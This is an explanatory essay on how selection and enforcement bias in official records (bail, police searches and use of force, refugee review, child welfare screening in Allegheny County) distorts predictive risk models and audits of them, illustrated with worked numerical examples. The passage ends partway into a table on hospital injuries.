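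Norris studied the next stage, where rejected claimants ask the Federal Court to review their cases. One judge decides whether the claimant has an arguable case and, if so, another holds a full hearing. The court assigns both judges more or less at random. If two judges let the same share of claimants through to a hearing, but more of one judge's claimants go on to win, that judge is better at recognising strong cases, though both are equally strict.

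Using a statistical model built on this idea, Norris estimated that equally strict judges would disagree about 13 per cent of claimants, and that an equally strict colleague would have rejected 58 per cent of the claims an average judge approved. The second figure is higher because it covers only approved claims, and judges reject most claims. If two judges each approve 10 claimants out of 100, and only 4 of them are the same people, the judges disagree about 12 claimants, but each would reject 6 of the 10 people the other approved.

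Staff can disagree with one another and still produce a pattern across the whole agency, as child protection in Michigan shows. In *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*, Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 200,000 allegations. Calls go to whichever screener has waited longest, and most investigators take cases in rotation. Calls about Black children were 55 per cent more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. They measured this potential by whether a new investigation followed within six months, which depends partly on the agency. Screeners accounted for between 13 and 19 per cent of the disparity and investigators for the rest.

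Almost all the disparity was in high-risk cases, where 8.5 per cent of calls about Black children led to foster care, compared with 4.5 per cent for white children. This could mean that the agency removes too many Black children. Baron and colleagues suggest that it may instead be leaving too many white children in danger, because earlier research in Michigan found that high-risk children did better in foster care. The records don't show which group the agency treated correctly. In high-risk cases, investigators were also less likely to remove children of their own race, and most investigators in Michigan are white, so the pattern in the records depends partly on whom the agency employs.

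### Discretion, private information and error

Disagreement may be by design, since a legal standard such as "clear and convincing evidence" leaves officials room for judgement. Officials may also know things that aren't in the file. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, distinguishes useful information of this kind, such as signs of remorse, from noise, such as the effects of fatigue.

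Private information can explain why a judge treats two matching files differently. It doesn't explain as well why judges who see thousands of similar defendants release very different shares of them, unless some judges find or use it better than others. There is some evidence that they do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 judges, in which a minority did better than an algorithm when they overrode its advice. Extra details from the case reports, such as aggravating circumstances, helped predict these judges' decisions. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is not a particularly good predictor of risk.

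Noise seems to harm most judges' decisions more than unrecorded information helps them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model only to imitate New York judges, and that in simulations its decisions reduced crime more than the judges' own. Such a model learns what judges usually do with a given kind of file and ignores unrecorded details specific to one hearing. If those details had mostly helped the judges, ignoring them should have made the decisions worse.

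Judges may also differ in how they weigh needless detention against crime, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out is not irrational. Evidence from New York suggests that this is not the only difference. If it were, judges would rank defendants in the same order, and a strict judge would detain everyone a lenient judge detained, plus the next most dangerous. Instead, the additional people whom stricter judges detained came from the whole range of predicted risk. Arnold and colleagues also found that judges with similar release rates had different misconduct rates among the people they released, and the refugee judges Norris studied disagreed even when they were equally strict.

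Judges could rank people differently for moral reasons. One magistrate may see a defendant's youth as a reason for mercy and another as a sign of danger. In the refugee cases, however, Norris found suggestive evidence that error was the main cause of these differences. Judges in their first five years were less consistent when the court was busy, while more experienced judges were not affected. A heavier workload seems unlikely to change only the newer judges' values. Judges also became more consistent with experience, especially in their first year, but this is harder to interpret because a new judge may be learning to recognise a strong claim or picking up her colleagues' habits.

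## How does the way cases enter the records change what a model learns?

Records could mislead a model even if every official agreed about every case, because officials decide only the cases that reach them. Nobody records thefts that go unnoticed or the contents of pockets that officers don't search. And when a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody can find out whether he would have come to court if released.

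### Two districts with the same amount of crime

Suppose two districts each have 10,000 residents, and 10 per cent of the residents in each commit an offence every year. Police patrol one district heavily and the other lightly.

| | Heavily patrolled | Lightly patrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Offenders | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of offenders the police catch | 30% | 10% |
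| Offenders on record | 300 | 100 |

A model trained on these records, with the district as a feature, would predict a risk of 3 per cent in the heavily patrolled district and 1 per cent in the other. Arrests really are three times as common in the heavily patrolled district, but offending is equally common in both. This is enforcement bias, a difference between groups in recorded wrongdoing that comes from how closely officials watch each group or how harshly they treat it.

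Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. With a million residents in each district, the records would show 30,000 offenders in one and 10,000 in the other. The usual test of a model doesn't help either, because its predictions would be accurate when compared with next year's arrests. If the police then sent more patrols to the district with the higher score, they could widen the gap between the two districts' records.

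Giving the model more information can make things worse. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) shows that adding a person's neighbourhood can improve predictions of arrest while making predictions of offending less accurate. The two districts show how this could happen. Assume that the same people offend every year and that the police never arrest an innocent person. Then consider only the residents whom the police did not arrest this year:

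| | Heavily patrolled | Lightly patrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Residents without an arrest | 9,700 | 9,900 |
| Offenders among them | 700 (7.2%) | 900 (9.1%) |
| Of these, arrested next year | 210 (2.2%) | 90 (0.9%) |

A model that has the district as an input will rate these residents as more than twice as risky in the heavily patrolled district, although they are slightly less likely to be offenders there. Without that input, the model will give them all the same score, which is closer to the truth.

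For the same reason, two people with identical arrest records may have behaved quite differently. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) warns that when auditors compare people with similar arrest histories, a risk tool can therefore look fairer than it is. The paper tries to correct for this in Harris County by using national surveys to estimate how often offences lead to arrest, then dividing the number of arrests by that rate to estimate the number of offences.

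This correction works in the two districts if the rates are right, since 300 ÷ 0.3 and 100 ÷ 0.1 are both 1,000. But if an analyst thinks the police catch only 5 per cent of offenders in the lightly patrolled district, instead of 10, the estimate there doubles to 2,000. Errors in the rate matter most where the police catch few offenders. A national survey also may not reflect policing in Houston very well.

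The direction of enforcement bias also depends on the offence. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) cites ample evidence that racial minorities in the United States face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, which police find mainly by looking for them. But for violent crime, several earlier analyses found that police arrested Black offenders at lower rates than white offenders. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) also reports that, on the limited evidence available, unequal enforcement plays only a small role in arrests for violence. The analyses of violent crime cover offences known to the police, so they exclude unreported assaults. Still, an analyst who assumed that arrests always exaggerate offending by minorities might correct the figures for violence in the wrong direction.

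Proxy labels also cause problems outside policing. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that predicts homelessness in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using a person's use of homelessness services as the label. This label misses people who sleep in cars or on friends' sofas. The researchers counted service use over a full 12 months so that the count would always include a winter, when homeless people in the county are particularly likely to go to a shelter. In a warmer place, the same label would probably miss more people.

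### Outcomes that nobody can observe

With selective labels, the outcome is missing for some people, such as detained defendants. An agency that turns away a call may never learn whether the child was in danger. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that banks don't observe whether the people they refuse would have repaid a loan.

Missing outcomes would do little harm if officials chose cases at random, but they usually choose using information the analyst doesn't have. Suppose 100 young defendants look identical in the data, but 20 of them have gang tattoos, which the judge can see. If released, 12 of those 20 would miss court, as would 8 of the other 80. The judge detains everyone with a tattoo. The records then show that 8 of the 80 released defendants missed court, or 10 per cent, although 20 per cent of the whole group would have done so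 if released. A model trained on these records would underestimate the risk of releasing all 100.

When officers search only people who look suspicious, the people they search are more likely than average to be carrying something illegal. A model trained on the search results will therefore overestimate that likelihood for everyone else.

*The Selective Labels Problem* adds that missing outcomes make a model harder to evaluate as well as to train. An analyst can check predictions only for defendants whom judges released, and a model could predict well for those defendants but badly for the ones judges jailed.

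In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) found a way around part of this problem in the New York bail records. Their method relies on the rota giving judges similar defendants and on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 15 of those released miss court. A stricter judge releases 80 of a similar 100, and 13 of those miss court. A model then chooses the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to detain. If 6 of those 10 missed court, the remaining 80 include only 9 who did, compared with the stricter judge's 13. Every outcome in this calculation is on record because the lenient judge released all 90.

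In the real data, the most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 per cent of defendants. The next most lenient fifth detained a further 6.6 per cent of defendants, which reduced failures to appear by 9.9 per cent. If these judges had chosen the extra defendants in order of predicted risk, detaining the same number would have reduced failures by 20.1 per cent, and detaining only a further 2.8 per cent would have achieved the 9.9 per cent reduction.

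The comparison would be unfair if the most lenient judges were unusually good at spotting bad risks from unrecorded details, because the people they released would then be unusually safe. To check this, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model only on defendants released by the most lenient judges and used it to predict outcomes for defendants released by stricter judges, and the predictions were about right on average.

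The method can evaluate only recommendations to detain more people. If the model recommends releasing someone whom every judge would have detained, the records contain no outcome for that person. Kleinberg and colleagues filled these gaps with the outcomes of similar defendants who had been released, and estimated that using predicted risk to decide whom to detain would reduce failures to appear by 24.7 per cent without detaining more people. When they assumed the worst case, that everyone detained by the most lenient judges would have missed court, about 58 per cent of the estimated reduction remained.

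Few agencies have records as convenient as New York's. If one screener takes every call in a county, an analyst can't compare lenient officials with strict ones, and even the most lenient screener can't investigate a family that nobody has reported. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when officials know things that aren't in the records, an analyst can generally calculate only a range for how well a model would do. An exact figure requires stronger assumptions, in particular that people with missing outcomes are no riskier than others who look the same in the data.

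### Filling in the missing outcomes

In some datasets, the missing outcomes don't look missing. Jailers take detained defendants to court, so the records accurately show that nearly all of them appeared. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, studied 90,732 Pennsylvania cases from 2016 to 2020. Where a judge had denied bail, only 0.01 per cent of cases recorded a failure to appear, usually because of an extreme event such as an escape or a death.

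They call such labels indeterminate, because the recorded outcome doesn't show what the defendant would have done if released. An analyst has to decide what to do with them. Suppose that out of 100 defendants, a judge releases 60, of whom 6 miss court, and detains 40, all of whom "appear". Three simple rules give very different failure rates:

| What the analyst does with the 40 | Assumption about them | Failure rate |
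|---|---|---|
| Keeps the recorded label | All would have appeared | 6 in 100, or 6% |
| Relabels them as failures | None would have appeared | 46 in 100, or 46% |
| Leaves them out | They would have behaved like the 60 | 6 in 60, or 10% |

Steging and Zbiegień also tested two statistical adjustments. One gives extra weight to released defendants who resemble detained ones, and the other labels each detained defendant based on the most similar released defendants. If those similar defendants missed court 20 per cent of the time, the estimated failure rate would be about 14 per cent. Both adjustments depend on the file containing whatever made the judge choose detention.

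They trained three kinds of model under each of the five rules. The choice of rule changed the predictions more than the choice of model did, although giving extra weight to some defendants had almost the same result as leaving out the indeterminate cases. None of the models predicted very well. Even for defendants whose outcomes were known, they scored only about 10 or 11 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect.

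An analyst who relabels every detained defendant as a failure treats the judge's suspicion as proof, so the model learns to defer to earlier judges. Keeping the recorded label instead treats attendance under guard as voluntary. Steging and Zbiegień suggest that the two rules could at least set limits, since the true rate in the example must lie between 6 and 46 per cent. They also note that a defendant can't easily challenge an invented label, because he can't show what he would have done if released.

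Deciding which labels are indeterminate requires judgement. Steging and Zbiegień included defendants who didn't pay the bail a judge had set among the indeterminate cases, although the judge had arguably granted them bail. People who can't afford their bail make up about a third of those in pretrial detention in the United States, so this choice affects many cases.

### When biased searches make a model more lenient

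Rambachan and Roth (2020) prove in *Bias In, Bias Out* that, under certain conditions, the more biased officials are against a group, the more lenient a model trained on their decisions is towards that group. They call this bias reversal, and it contradicts the common assumption that such a model must repeat the officials' bias.

In the paper's main example, police officers decide whom to search for contraband. An officer searches a white pedestrian if the chance of finding something is at least c, and a Black pedestrian if it is at least c − τ. The number τ measures the bias, which could come from hostility, a lower burden of searching, or a mistaken belief. These explanations are as hard to separate here as they were in the child protection office.

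Suppose officers see 100 white and 100 Black pedestrians who behave in exactly the same way. In each group:

- 20 look very suspicious, and 10 of them are carrying contraband
- 30 look slightly suspicious, and 6 of them are carrying contraband
- 50 don't look suspicious, and 1 of them is carrying contraband

The true rate is therefore 17 per cent in both groups. Let c be 0.4 and τ be 0.3. Officers then search white pedestrians only if they look very suspicious, but search Black pedestrians who look even slightly suspicious. They search 20 white pedestrians and find contraband on 10, a hit rate of 50 per cent. They search 50 Black pedestrians and find contraband on 16, a hit rate of 32 per cent.

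The officers don't record how suspicious anyone looked, so a model trained on the search results will predict that Black pedestrians are less risky. If the officers were so biased that they searched every Black pedestrian, the hit rate for that group would fall to 17 per cent. Without bias, it would be 50 per cent for both groups.

The result depends on what the model predicts and on whom the training data include:

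| What the model predicts | People in the training data | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraband, if searched | Only those searched | 50% | 32% |
| Being searched | Everyone | 20% | 50% |
| Being searched and found with contraband | Everyone | 10% | 16% |

Only the model trained on the results of searches favours Black pedestrians. A model trained to predict searches copies the officers' bias directly. A model trained to predict successful searches does too, because it counts everyone the officers didn't search as innocent. The two districts' arrest records likewise counted 700 undetected offenders in one and 900 in the other as law-abiding.

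Bias reversal therefore requires that officials observe the outcome only for the people they select, set a lower threshold for one group, and use relevant information that the analyst lacks. The analyst must also train the model only on the people selected, without correcting for how officials chose them.

The label must also be accurate. If officers ignore half the contraband they find on white pedestrians, the recorded hit rate for that group falls from 50 to 25 per cent, and Black pedestrians, at 32 per cent, now look riskier. Planting evidence on Black pedestrians would have a similar effect. In both cases the bias changes the recorded outcomes as well as who is searched, and it can outweigh the effect of the lower threshold.

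The theorem describes how predictions change as bias increases, so it doesn't imply that the model will always rate the disadvantaged group as safer. It also assumes the model can use race. If the analyst removes race and the other features don't reveal it, the effect can be in either direction. Rambachan and Roth warn that other kinds of discrimination, such as reliance on stereotypes, may lead to different results.

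Rambachan and Roth illustrated the theorem with records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, under which police stopped people in the street more than 4 million times between 2008 and 2013. They created datasets with different amounts of bias by removing some of the searches that officers had carried out, and they hid the officers' stated reasons for the stops from the models. As bias against Black people increased, the model trained on search results placed fewer of them in the riskier half, while the models trained on the other two labels placed more of them there. Because Rambachan and Roth created the differences in bias themselves, the exercise shows that the mechanism works with realistic data but doesn't measure how biased the police were.

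Bias can also keep people out of the data. If a manager hires only outstanding Black applicants, the records will show Black employees performing very well, and a model trained on those records will favour Black applicants. If a manager deliberately accepts weaker applicants from some group, the model may learn to give applicants from that group lower scores.

Anyone trying to infer values from such a model could get them backwards. They might take the low score for Black pedestrians as a sign that the police trust them, when the score is low only because officers search them on weaker suspicion.

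### Bias that stop records hide

Records that leave out people officers saw but did not stop can also hide discrimination from an auditor. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, consider how often police use force. An officer sees someone, decides whether to stop them, and may then use force, but the files include only the people who were stopped.

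Suppose officers encounter equal numbers of white and minority civilians in identical circumstances. In 100 encounters with each group, the situation is serious enough that officers would stop anyone, and they use force against 20 people from each group. In another 100 encounters with each group, the situation is minor. Officers stop all the minority civilians and use force against 10 of them, but they don't stop any of the white civilians.

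| | White civilians | Minority civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Serious encounters that led to a stop | 100 | 100 |
| Minor encounters that led to a stop | 0 | 100 |
| Uses of force | 20 | 30 |
| Force per recorded stop | 20% | 15% |

Minority civilians experienced force 30 times and white civilians 20, and the difference comes entirely from stops that officers would not have made if the person had been white. Yet the files seem to show that officers are rougher with white people. Controlling for age or location wouldn't correct this, because the files contain no minor encounters with white civilians to compare.

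Knox and colleagues derive a correction. Let ρ be the share of minority stops that officers would not have made if the person had been white. The extra force per minority stop is then

minority rate − (1 − ρ) × white rate

In the example, ρ is 0.5, so the answer is 0.15 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.05. Multiplying by 200 stops gives the 10 extra uses of force.

They applied this method to about 5 million stops in New York from 2003 to 2013, which the economist Roland Fryer had analysed. The conventional approach implied that about 10 per cent of the force used against Black and Hispanic civilians would not have occurred if they had been white. The correction raised that figure to 39 per cent, and raised the estimated number of discriminatory handcuffings from about 10,000 to 56,000.

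The stop records contain almost no information about ρ. Knox and colleagues took a value of 0.32 for Black civilians from earlier research that compared stops with arrest rates. Other researchers had found that stops of Black civilians produced evidence of the suspected crime less often than comparable stops of white civilians, which implied a value of at least 0.34. A low hit rate can make a model lenient, but it also suggests that officers acted on weaker suspicion. In a *Corrigendum* (2026), Knox and colleagues report that a coding error had set ρ to 0.35 instead of 0.32 for Black civilians in one table. The corrected estimates differ only slightly, and the conclusions are unchanged.

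The correction also assumes that the files record every use of force, and that officers never stop a white person they would have let pass had that person belonged to a minority. Force must be at least as likely in serious encounters as in discriminatory stops. Finally, after accounting for recorded details such as the precinct, officers must encounter white and minority people in comparable circumstances. Testing this last assumption requires data on the people officers let pass.

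### The dispute over stop records

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, argue that selection is a less general problem than Knox and colleagues suggest. For example, a prosecutor who decides whether to charge people after an arrest sees each case only through a written report. The police may have discriminated in making the arrests, but an analyst with the same reports can compare cases that are alike except for the stated race of the person arrested. This can show whether the prosecutor discriminates, even if the police did too.

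Their argument assumes subset ignorability. Among arrested people with the same recorded facts, race must be unrelated to how the prosecutor would decide if she believed the person was Black, or if she believed the person was white. The assumption fails if, for example, prosecutors read witness statements that the analyst doesn't have, and those statements are more common in one group's cases.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. In the example about force, suppose the files recorded whether each encounter was serious. Officers used force in 20 per cent of serious stops in both groups, so the comparable cases would show no sign of discrimination after the stop. Discriminatory stops would still have led to 10 extra uses of force against minority civilians. Gaebler and colleagues want to measure the later decision on its own, while Knox and colleagues mainly want to know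 how the whole encounter would have gone for someone of another race.

They also disagree about how often the records are good enough. Knox and colleagues find it highly implausible that police files contain everything that matters, because an officer's sense of threat can affect both the stop and the use of force. That objection is strong for street stops but weaker for prosecutors who work from a written file. Child welfare screening probably falls in between, because the screener hears the caller's voice before writing the file.

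Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, raise the different objection that Knox and colleagues focus mostly on people the police stopped. The effect of race within that group can have the opposite sign from its effect across all encounters. Even if officers discriminate against minorities both in stopping people and in using force, the average effect among those stopped can be negative.

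Zhao and colleagues prefer to compare the risk of force across all encounters. They multiply the ratio of force rates in the stop records by a bias factor, which is the odds that a stop involves a minority civilian divided by the odds that an encounter does. In the example, the ratio in the records is 0.15 ÷ 0.20, or 0.75. The odds are 2 to 1 among stops and 1 to 1 among encounters, so the bias factor is 2 and the corrected ratio is 1.5. This equals the ratio of 30 uses of force against minority civilians to 20 against white civilians, because the two groups have the same number of encounters.

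Using the New York records, Zhao and colleagues found that ignoring selection might understate the effect of race on the risk of force by a factor of 10 or more. But they had no data on whom officers saw, so they estimated the racial mix of encounters from surveys of the population and of people's contacts with the police. If officers spend more time in minority neighbourhoods, the population's racial mix will understate how often they meet minority civilians, and the corrected ratio will be too high. Knox and colleagues are sceptical of using population figures this way, partly because police often stop people who live elsewhere.

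They propose collecting the missing data for traffic stops. Speed cameras already photograph passing cars, and researchers could match a random sample of number plates with police files to see which drivers officers stopped and which they ignored. The other distortions also require information from outside the usual files, or at least a comparison that analysts don't routinely make:

| Distortion | Direction | What would reveal it |
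|---|---|---|
| Officials detect more of one group's offences | The group they watch more closely looks riskier | Surveys that estimate how many offences go unrecorded |
| Officials observe outcomes only for people they consider safe, as with bail | Risk looks too low for people like those detained | Comparing lenient and strict officials who receive similar cases |
| Officials observe outcomes only for people they suspect, as with searches | Risk looks too high for people in general | Checking some cases at random |
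| Officers search one group on weaker suspicion but record the results accurately | That group looks less risky to a model trained on search results | Comparing hit rates, though these can also differ for other reasons |
| Analysts count people whom nobody checked as innocent | The group that officials check more often looks riskier | Finding out how the dataset codes people whom nobody checked |
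| Analysts fill in outcomes for people in detention | Depends on the rule they use | Retraining the model under several rules and comparing its predictions |
| Officers stop one group for things they ignore in another | Later mistreatment of that group looks milder, or seems to favour it | Data on people whom officers saw but did not stop |

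## What does child welfare screening show?

Child welfare records have gaps like those in records of arrests and searches, because an agency learns little about a family that nobody reports or investigates. Since August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used such records to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. Its model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, is an unusually good case because the county has published its methods, several teams have studied its effects, and a group of critics has retrained it.

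### From a phone call to a score

State law requires the county to investigate every report that alleges abuse or severe neglect. Staff decide whether to investigate the rest, which mostly concern less serious neglect. Pennsylvania leaves these referrals out of the national dataset. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, studied 79,725 of them from 2010 to 2019. The county investigated 44 per cent of these referrals, which made up 85 per cent of all referrals in the sample.

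After taking down the caller's account, the screener runs the tool. *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), a collection of technical reports and evaluations from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, describes the tool. It uses a county database that links 21 sources, including records of child protection, jail, juvenile probation and publicly funded mental health and drug treatment. For the first version, the developers tried more than 800 variables and kept 112. For the second, which the county introduced in December 2018, they kept 126 out of 451. They added birth records and the current allegations. They dropped public benefits and most of the mental health data because the definitions had changed.

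For each child, the model estimates the probability that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. The county converts this into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers 5 per cent of the children in older data, so a 20 means the child's estimated risk would have been in the top 5 per cent. In the test data, only about 55 per cent of the children who scored 20 went into care.

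The screener sees only the highest score in the household. If that score is 18 or more and there is a child under 16, the screen shows "High-Risk Protocol" instead of a number, and the county investigates unless a supervisor overrides the default. If the highest score is 12 or less and every child is at least 7, the tool recommends not investigating. Otherwise, staff see the number and decide for themselves. The investigators who visit the family never see the score.

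### Choosing something to predict

To measure the risk to a child directly, the developers would have needed to follow children for whom nobody had intervened. They point out that no such data exist, because the agency starts making decisions as soon as someone calls. They considered several substitutes:

| Possible label | Who or what produces it | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed neglect | A caseworker's finding | Rejected it, because for these referrals "substantiated" has no very meaningful definition |
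| Death or near-death from maltreatment | An event, though officials classify it | Rejected it as too rare, with 21 suitable cases in about five years |
| Another report after the county turns one away | Someone in the community | Used it in the first version only |
| Removal after the county investigates | The agency and a judge | Used it in both versions |

The first version therefore had two models, one for removal and one for new reports, and displayed the higher score. If a child scored 12 for removal and 15 for a new report, the screener would see 15.

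The developers dropped the second model, which predicted new reports, because these were less closely linked to serious abuse. Parents fighting over custody, for example, may report each other repeatedly. Reporting was also the stage at which Black children were most overrepresented. When the developers compared both models' scores with hospital injuries, the scores for new reports added nothing to the removal scores.

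These are good reasons, but they led the county to drop the label based on new reports. It had described those reports as independent of its child welfare system because they come from the community. The label it kept depends much more on what its own staff do.

### What a removal records

The county's descriptions of the score don't always match the label, which is removal from home. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood of "harm within two years". An excerpt from another of the department's pages refers instead to "future involvement in child welfare". A child can be harmed without being removed from home, and an agency can visit a family for years without removing anyone.

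For a family under investigation, the chance of removal is roughly

P(removal) = P(agency seeks removal) × P(judge agrees, if the agency seeks it)

The county argues that removal is "reasonably independent" of the agency because a judge decides and lawyers represent the parents, the children and the county. This is a real safeguard, but it applies only to cases that reach court. A judge can refuse a weak request but can't remove a child whose case nobody brings. Suppose two teams each investigate 100 equally dangerous families. One team requests 20 removals and the judge grants 15, while the other requests 10 and the judge grants 9. The judge has narrowed the gap between the teams, but the records still show removal rates of 15 and 9 per cent.

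The services available to families also affect the label. If one team can arrange drug treatment for a parent this week and the other has a long waiting list, the first may avoid a removal that the second thinks necessary. A model trained on the results would rate the second team's families as more dangerous.

A removal order does contain a normative signal, because courts order removal when there are imminent and unresolved concerns about a child's safety, often as a last resort. But a screener decides whether someone should visit the family, which is a different question. If a family needs help but is very unlikely to lose a child, a model trained to predict removal is likely to give it a low score, even though a visit might do a lot of good.

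### What the critics found

In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit organisation of statisticians, published an audit of the tool. According to HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool*, the ACLU became involved after the Justice Department grew concerned about the tool's effect on parents with disabilities. The county supplied the data and the model's weights. ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* reports the results, mostly for a slightly updated form of the second version, though the county had moved to a third version by the time the audit appeared.

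The auditors argue that the developers made policy decisions that looked technical. For example, the developers of the first version called their cut-off for keeping a variable "rather arbitrary". That cut-off could determine whether a parent's psychiatric diagnosis affected the chance of an investigation.

The choice to show the highest score in the household had larger effects. The audit describes a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose scores are 5, 10 and 18. The report is about the 5-year-old, but the whole family counts as high risk because of the teenager. By design, about 15 per cent of children score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were unrelated, the chance that at least one of three children did so would be

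1 − 0.85³ ≈ 0.39

or 39 per cent. Siblings share parents and much of their history, so the real increase is smaller, but larger families are still more likely to reach the threshold. Household size doesn't explain the racial gap, however, because Black households also had higher average scores than other households of the same size.

The auditors also objected to variables that record whether someone has *ever* been in a system. A parent who once spent a night in the county jail carries that record permanently, even without a conviction. These records are much more common in Black households, which the audit defines as those with at least one Black member:

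| | Black households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has been on juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| Someone has been in the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Someone has been eligible for certain public benefits | 97% | 80% |
| The tool would label the household high risk | 33% | 20% |

(The version that the auditors tested didn't use the public benefits data, though the first version did.)

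On disability, the auditors compared people whose data were identical except that the alleged perpetrator had a record of using behavioural health services, which cover mental health and addiction. Those with the record scored up to 3 points higher. That can raise a score from 15, which leaves the decision to staff, to 18, which triggers the default. The county's data come from public services, so a parent who paid for private treatment would probably have no such record.

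The auditors then retrained the model without the disputed data. They measured its accuracy by the chance that a child who was later removed scores higher than one who wasn't, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Leaving out juvenile probation data reduced this chance from 0.739 to 0.737, and leaving out the "ever" variables had the same effect. The auditors conclude that the county didn't need these data for accuracy, so using them was a policy choice.

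That seems right, but removing the variables wouldn't necessarily remove most of the disparity. Among referrals that named at least five people, the tool would have recommended investigating 47.4 per cent of Black households and 30 per cent of others. Without the "ever" variables, the gap fell only from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points. Other variables carry much of the same information, and some of the gap may reflect real differences in danger. The audit can't separate these explanations because it measures success by the same record of child removals that the model was trained to predict.

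### How the county replies

The auditors asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received no reply when they published. In April 2024, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services defended the tool in a review of research, without citing the audit. It mainly argues that critics should compare the tool with the screening that came before it. Before the tool, screeners could look up most of the same records but had no consistent way to weigh them. They investigated almost half of the referrals that the model would have rated lowest and turned away a quarter of those it would have rated highest.

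The review also compares predictive models with the checklists that many states use. In a Californian study, 74.9 per cent of the children whom a model rated in the highest-risk 7 per cent went into foster care, compared with 50.3 per cent of an equally large group that a standard checklist rated as highest risk. This is strong evidence that the model predicts placements better than the checklist, but it doesn't show whether the placements were right.

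The county's 2019 documents answer some of the audit's points. They state that the model doesn't use race, because adding it didn't improve accuracy. (HRDAG's web page lists race among the inputs, which appears to be a mistake.) They also acknowledge that criminal history could bring race in indirectly, and recommend monitoring for this. They report that receiving public benefits lowered the score for 45 per cent of families. They don't offer much of an answer to the complaint that a parent can never get rid of an old jail record.

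### Whether the racial gap narrowed

The county's strongest reply is that racial disparities became smaller once staff had the tool. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* reports that the gap in investigation rates for the highest-risk referrals fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points, a drop of 83 per cent. That figure comes from a 2023 draft by Rittenhouse and colleagues. Their published article has more modest results:

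| Gap between Black and white children's referrals | Before the tool | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations, all referrals | 10.9 points | 3.3 points |
| Investigations, referrals with similar scores and circumstances | 6.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Investigations, highest-risk referrals | 9.2 points | 6.0 points |
| Removals within three months | 3.5 points | 1.7 points |

The article discloses that two of its three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, helped build the tool under contract to the county and still work with it on other projects. This is a reason to look closely at the method, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

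Rittenhouse and colleagues compared the racial gap in investigations before and after August 2016, which assumes that the gap would otherwise have stayed the same. They found no consistent earlier trend. The overall gap fell sharply in the first year and then partly returned, but the reduction lasted among high-risk referrals. For removals, they used abuse reports as a control group. This is a better comparison because the county must investigate these reports, and the tool plays no part in the decision. It gave the 1.7 points in the table, although the result is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level.

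In 2019, Stanford researchers the county had hired as independent evaluators also found smaller disparities. After the county began using the tool, it opened cases for more white children and investigated slightly fewer Black children. However, children whose reports the county turned away were no less likely than before to be reported again.

The audit and these evaluations can both be right. The auditors compared how often the tool flags different households, while the evaluators compared what staff did before and after they had it. Suppose there are 100 referrals for each group, and the tool flags 33 Black and 20 white households as high risk:

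| Flagged households that staff investigate | Black | White | Gap in rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 25 of 33 (76%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 16 points |
| With the tool | 28 of 33 (85%) | 17 of 20 (85%) | None |

In this invented example, the tool flags far more Black households, but the gap in how staff treat flagged households disappears because staff investigate more families of both races, especially white families. Rittenhouse and colleagues think something similar happened in Allegheny County, where the tool seems to have increased investigations of high-risk white families in particular.

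Whether this was an improvement depends on how investigations affect families. Rittenhouse and colleagues count a case as missed if the county turned away a referral and a child entered foster care within six months. Missed cases fell by 22 per cent for white children and 11 per cent for Black children. Investigations that didn't lead to foster care also fell overall, by 4 per cent in each group, but they rose among high-risk referrals. The researchers argue that these families may still have benefited from services. A parent who sees investigations mainly as punishment would probably disagree.

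These measures have the same weakness as the model because they treat a removal as proof of severe maltreatment. Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge that removal decisions can be mistaken or biased, but think the tool is unlikely to have changed how often that happens. If so, the trend in these measures could be informative even though their level isn't. But if officials remove Black children too readily, as the study of Michigan's screeners and investigators suggests they might, a tool that predicts removals perfectly would reproduce that pattern in who gets investigated.

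### Checking the score against injuries

The developers linked referrals to records from the children's hospital in Pittsburgh to find out whether the score reflects danger to children or just the agency's behaviour. This is a much better test of the score than checking whether it predicts another agency decision, because the county doesn't decide which children get injured.

For the first version, they took the highest removal score each child had ever received and looked for hospital visits at any time:

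| Reason for hospital visit | Children who scored 1 | Children who scored 20 |
|---|---|---|
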